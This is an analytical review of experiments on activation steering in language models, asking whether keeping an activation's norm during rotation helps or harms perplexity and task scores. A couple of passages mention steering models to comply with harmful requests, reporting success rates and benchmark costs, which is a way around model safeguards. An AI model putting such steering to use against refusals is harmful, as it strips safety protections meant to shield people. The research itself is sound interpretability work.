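Testing whether keeping the norm helps requires steering activations to the same direction with different lengths, which Aparin and Gaintseva did in seven models. The norm made little difference when the rotation was small. When the rotation was large, models whose activations kept their norm predicted ordinary text much worse than models whose activations grew. This counts against the view of You and colleagues that norm-preserving rotation is a "robust and effective primitive", at least for strong steering.

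### Six steering methods

The six steering methods in the comparison differ in whether they keep an activation's norm and whether they bring every token to the same concept score. All of them move the activation $x$ within the plane that contains $x$ and the concept's unit vector $s$.

| Method | What it does | Keeps the norm | Same score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | adds a fixed vector | no | no |
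| CAA-r | adds a fixed vector, then restores the norm | yes | no |
| AS | turns by a fixed angle | yes | no |
| CAA-m | adds the multiple of $s$ that reaches the target score | no | yes |
| S | rotates to the target score | yes | yes |
| SN | rotates to the target score, then multiplies the norm by $\beta$ | only if $\beta = 1$ | yes |

One formula covers the last three. Let $r$ be the activation's norm, $c$ its concept score before steering, $\gamma$ the target score, and $v$ the unit vector along the part of $x$ that is perpendicular to $s$. Then

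$$y = \beta\, r\left(\gamma\, s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\; v\right)$$

S sets $\beta$ to 1, and SN lets the researcher choose it. CAA-m is equivalent to setting $\beta = \sqrt{(1-c^2)/(1-\gamma^2)}$, which varies from token to token. The three methods therefore produce vectors that point in the same direction and differ only in length.

S stands for Spherical Steering, but it lacks the gate used in the method published by You et al. It rotates every token to the target cosine, even a token that has already passed it. With a target of 0.1, a token that starts at 0.3 turns away from the concept direction, and its angle to that direction grows from 73 to 84 degrees. The experiments therefore test norm preservation, not the full published method.

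### Models and measurements

Aparin and Gaintseva's seven models were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-70B and five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They steered each model at one layer, three quarters of the way through, and changed the activation at every token position. All methods used the same $s$, the difference between the mean activations for 256 positive and 256 negative examples. The target scores were 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which correspond to angles of 84, 73, 60 and 46 degrees from the concept direction.

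The concepts were the same as in the probing experiment. The task score for truthfulness was multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA. For the two film review datasets, it was the share of generated texts that were positive, and for CivilComments, the share that were not toxic.

Two other measurements tracked side effects. One was perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages, divided by the unsteered model's perplexity. The other was accuracy on 300 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning. The perplexity ratio measures how much steering worsens predictions of unrelated text, which is only an indirect measure of how fluently the steered model writes.

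### Rotation and addition at the same angle

Rotation makes room for the concept by shrinking everything else in the activation. Take an activation at right angles to the concept. After a rotation to a score of 0.7, the perpendicular part has $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}$, or 71 percent, of its original size. Addition leaves that part whole and lengthens the activation by 40 percent instead:

| Target score | Size of the perpendicular part after rotation (S) | Norm after addition (CAA-m) |
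|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 100.5% |
| 0.3 | 95.4% | 104.8% |
| 0.5 | 86.6% | 115.5% |
| 0.7 | 71.4% | 140.0% |

If a token starts at a different score $c$, the share of its perpendicular part that it keeps is the middle column divided by $\sqrt{1-c^2}$. For example, a token that starts at −0.3 keeps 75 percent at a target of 0.7.

Aparin and Gaintseva found similar results for rotation and addition at the lower scores, as expected, since the two methods hardly differ there. At the higher scores, rotation usually had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy than addition. The task scores were similar on average, though the better method varied with the model and the dataset.

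You et al. had rotated activations further without doing as much damage. Their settings for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B moved a token from 95 to 41 degrees, a score of 0.75, at the same layer that Aparin and Gaintseva used for this model. Most of the steered model's answers were still informative. The gate probably explains much of the difference, because it did not change any token that already leaned toward the concept. The two groups also computed their directions from different tokens and measured different things.

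### Restoring the norm after ordinary addition

CAA, CAA-r and AS each use one strength for all tokens. To compare them fairly, Aparin and Gaintseva searched for the strength at which the average concept score matched the target. The scores of individual tokens still varied widely.

CAA and CAA-r give each token the same direction, but CAA-r then restores the norm. The two methods had similar task scores and perplexities at all targets. The paper concludes that restoring the norm is not a reliable way to make steering more stable. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) go further in a summary on Gaintseva's website, dated 9 June, and say that restoring the norm worsens text quality. The small differences reported in the paper better support the weaker claim.

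This result is hard to reconcile with the comparison of S and CAA-m. In both pairs, the two methods share a direction and differ only in norm. At an average score of 0.7, a typical token's norm should differ by roughly 40 percent between the methods in each pair. Yet their results differed greatly in one pair and only slightly in the other. Aparin and Gaintseva do not resolve this discrepancy.

The first token might explain it. Gupta and colleagues found an average norm of 12 and a maximum of 549 in Llama-3-8B. If ordinary tokens have the average norm and the first token has the maximum, a fixed vector that turns an ordinary token by 44 degrees, from 90 to 46, would turn the first token by only 1.2 degrees. CAA and CAA-r would therefore barely turn the first token, while S, CAA-m and AS would turn it as far as any other token. Many attention heads use the first token as a sink, so turning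 it could do a lot of harm.

The results for AS fit this explanation. AS keeps the norm, as CAA-r does, but its perplexity was much higher than CAA-r's at large average scores. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap to how the turn is distributed across tokens. The first token could also explain it, because S and AS, the two methods that did the most damage, are also the two that both turn that token far and shrink its massive coordinates. CAA-m turns it just as far but leaves those coordinates at full size, so a later block can still cancel them by adding fixed values. This is speculation, but it would be easy to test by repeating the comparison without steering the first token.

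### Raising the norm after a rotation

In the most controlled experiment, which used SN, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated activations to each target score and then multiplied their norms by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. Here are the average results for three of the four factors. Perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered model's, and task gains are in percentage points.

| Target score | Perplexity, $\beta = 0.9$ | Perplexity, $\beta = 1$ | Perplexity, $\beta = 1.2$ | Task gain, $\beta = 0.9$ | Task gain, $\beta = 1$ | Task gain, $\beta = 1.2$ |
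|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, raising the norm by 20 percent cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the largest norm had the lowest perplexity in every run. At a score of 0.1, a larger norm raised perplexity slightly, so increasing the norm is not beneficial in itself.

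Any steering should raise perplexity somewhat. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows in a theoretical model that even weak steering raises the cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. On that scale, most of the damage comes from the change in direction, and only a small part from the norm. The logarithm of 151.8 is 5.0 and that of 83.5 is 4.4, so the larger norm removed about 12 percent of the added cross-entropy. The share is also 12 percent at a score of 0.5, but only 2 percent at 0.3. These figures use logarithms of the averages, which can differ from averages of the logarithms.

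A perplexity 84 times the normal level means the model is barely usable, even with the larger norm. The task gain was lower at 0.7 than at 0.5 for every norm tested. A score of 0.3 gave about 90 percent of the gain at 0.5 and raised perplexity by only 70 percent, so it looks like the most practical of the four settings. Changing the norm made almost no difference at that score, and the case for raising it is strongest at strengths that few people would want to use.

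The paper describes the norm as a control for stability that hardly affects the concept, because the task gains at each score differed by at most 2.5 points. But at a score of 0.7, that 2.5-point difference meant the gain roughly doubled, from 2.3 to 4.8. A model that produces broken text probably also expresses the concept poorly.

The website summary emphasizes the effect on the task more. In it, Aparin and Gaintseva report that a slightly smaller norm tends to improve task scores when steering is weak, and that the largest norm is better for both the task and the text when steering is strong. The results in the table match this, but the smaller norm improves scores by only about half a point, in an experiment with a single random seed.

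### Does the norm provide capacity?

Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize, but did not test, that an activation's norm partly determines how much information it can hold. Forcing a strong concept into a fixed norm would then leave less room for everything else the model needs. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, they describe this as competition between the concept and other features, which a larger norm reduces.

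The hypothesis has a problem if "room" means a share of the next sublayer's input. Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering* that RMSNorm makes any earlier change "effectively norm-preserving", so that input is the same after S as after CAA-m. At a score of 0.7, the proportions in both cases are 0.70 for the concept to 0.71 for the rest of the activation.

Any difference between the two methods must therefore arise from what later sublayers add to the residual stream. This follows from the architecture, although no one has measured it in these experiments. If CAA-m leaves the norm 40 percent larger than S does, the same small addition from a later sublayer turns the activation through an angle 29 percent smaller.

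A version of the capacity hypothesis survives this argument. Suppose an activation has norm 100 and is at right angles to the concept, and that later sublayers together add a vector of norm 60 perpendicular to both. If that vector is the same in all cases, the parts compare as follows at a score of 0.7:

| Treatment | Existing content | Concept | Later additions | Existing content ÷ later additions |
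|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 60 | 1.67 |
| Rotation (S) | 71 | 70 | 60 | 1.19 |
| Rotation, norm raised by 20% (SN) | 86 | 84 | 60 | 1.43 |
| Addition (CAA-m) | 100 | 98 | 60 | 1.67 |

Rotation keeps the usual ratio between the whole activation and what later sublayers add to it, while addition keeps the usual ratio between the existing content and those later additions. The second ratio may matter more, because later sublayers were trained on unsteered activations. For example, if a later block removes an old feature by adding its opposite, it will add the right amount after CAA-m but too much after S, which has already shrunk the feature to 71 percent of its original size. On this account, a larger norm helps because it keeps the existing content in proportion to later additions.

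If only that ratio mattered, the best $\beta$ for a token at right angles to the concept would be the one that restores its perpendicular part to its original norm. That is 1.005 at a score of 0.1, 1.05 at 0.3, 1.15 at 0.5 and 1.40 at 0.7. The measured optimum also rises with the score, but it is higher than predicted at 0.3, where factors of 1.1 and 1.2 tied for the lowest average perplexity and 1.2 was best in 40 of 70 runs. Larger norms may also help by reducing the relative effect of additions that later sublayers compute from a distorted input. At 0.7, the best value was the largest one tested, so the experiment does not show whether the optimum is near 1.40.

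Later sublayers can also repair some of the damage. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector into the residual stream and followed the activation through the remaining layers. The activation's direction gradually returned toward that of the undisturbed activation, and its component along the injected vector shrank exponentially. Additions unrelated to the injected vector could have reduced that component's share of the activation but not its size, so the later layers must have added vectors that partly cancelled it. However, the harmful effects of later additions seem to outweigh the repair, because S did worse than CAA-m at high scores even though it gives later layers more influence.

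If the norm acts only through later additions, it should have no effect when steering is applied after the last layer, and its effect should usually be larger when steering is applied earlier. Testing this would require repeating the $\beta$ experiment at several layers. The 70-billion-parameter model provides some evidence because 20 of its 80 layers came after the steering, compared with 8 of 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama models. At a score of 0.5, raising the norm by 20 percent cut the larger model's perplexity from 19.2 to 11.2 times the normal level, a larger reduction than the average across all models. At 0.7, the reduction was smaller than average, from 453 to 282 times the normal level, so the evidence is mixed.

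The argument does not apply to Vu and Nguyen's rotation method, which rotates the activation after each normalization layer, on the branch that leads into the sublayer. The residual stream keeps its original direction and norm until the sublayer adds its output, so the stream contains no steered activation whose norm could be raised.

### Changing the rest of the direction

Steered activations with the same norm and concept score can still differ in the direction of their part perpendicular to the concept. Aparin and Gaintseva also turned this part while keeping norm and score fixed, which moved the activation off the great circle between its starting point and the concept. Perplexity rose by 5 to 6 percent when they turned it by 5.7 degrees, and by 22 to 23 percent at 11.5 degrees. The increase was largest along directions in which activations vary most. They conclude that the great circle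 is the right path for the task as well as the shortest one, but they tested only eight cases and a few kinds of direction.

Nguyen and colleagues' method deliberately leaves the great circle to reduce its effect on other concepts. They compared it with great-circle rotation at the same norm and concept score while steering four models to comply with harmful requests. Averaged over all steering strengths, their method's perplexity was up to 2 percent lower, and accuracy on six benchmarks differed by at most 0.33 points in either direction. In these tests, leaving the great circle this way did little harm, but the benefits were small.

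### Other evidence on norm preservation

Results from Nguyen and colleagues seem to favour keeping the norm, but they did not compare the methods at matched angles. In Gemma-2-9B, additive steering strong enough to succeed on 30 to 40 percent of harmful requests lowered benchmark performance by 10 to 20 percent, while their norm-preserving method largely avoided this loss. Their additive baseline used the same strength for every token. Because norms vary widely in Gemma, that alone could rotate some tokens' activations much too far.

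*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) restored the norm after adding a steering vector to activations in Gemma-2-2B, and perplexity fell from about 82 to 30. The same change also limited the activation's component along the steering vector and penalized repeated words, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from restoring the norm. Limiting the component could also have weakened the steering.

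Wang and colleagues found that restoring the norm made steering slightly more successful in their safety experiments. This also favours keeping the norm, but it is evidence about steering success rather than side effects. They steered only the last token of the prompt, whereas Aparin and Gaintseva steered every token.

No one appears to have replicated the norm-scaling experiment. Sadeghi and Becker tested a gated rotation five months later, but they kept the norm unchanged in every run. The original results come from one random seed, two splits of the data, one layer per model and one way of computing concept directions. The paper reports 70 norm-scaling runs, but seven models, four datasets and two splits make 56, and it does not explain the difference. The ordering of the norms at a score of 0.7 was the same in the averages and in the largest model, so it is probably robust for this setup.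 The size of the effect, and whether it extends to gated methods and other layers, is much less certain.
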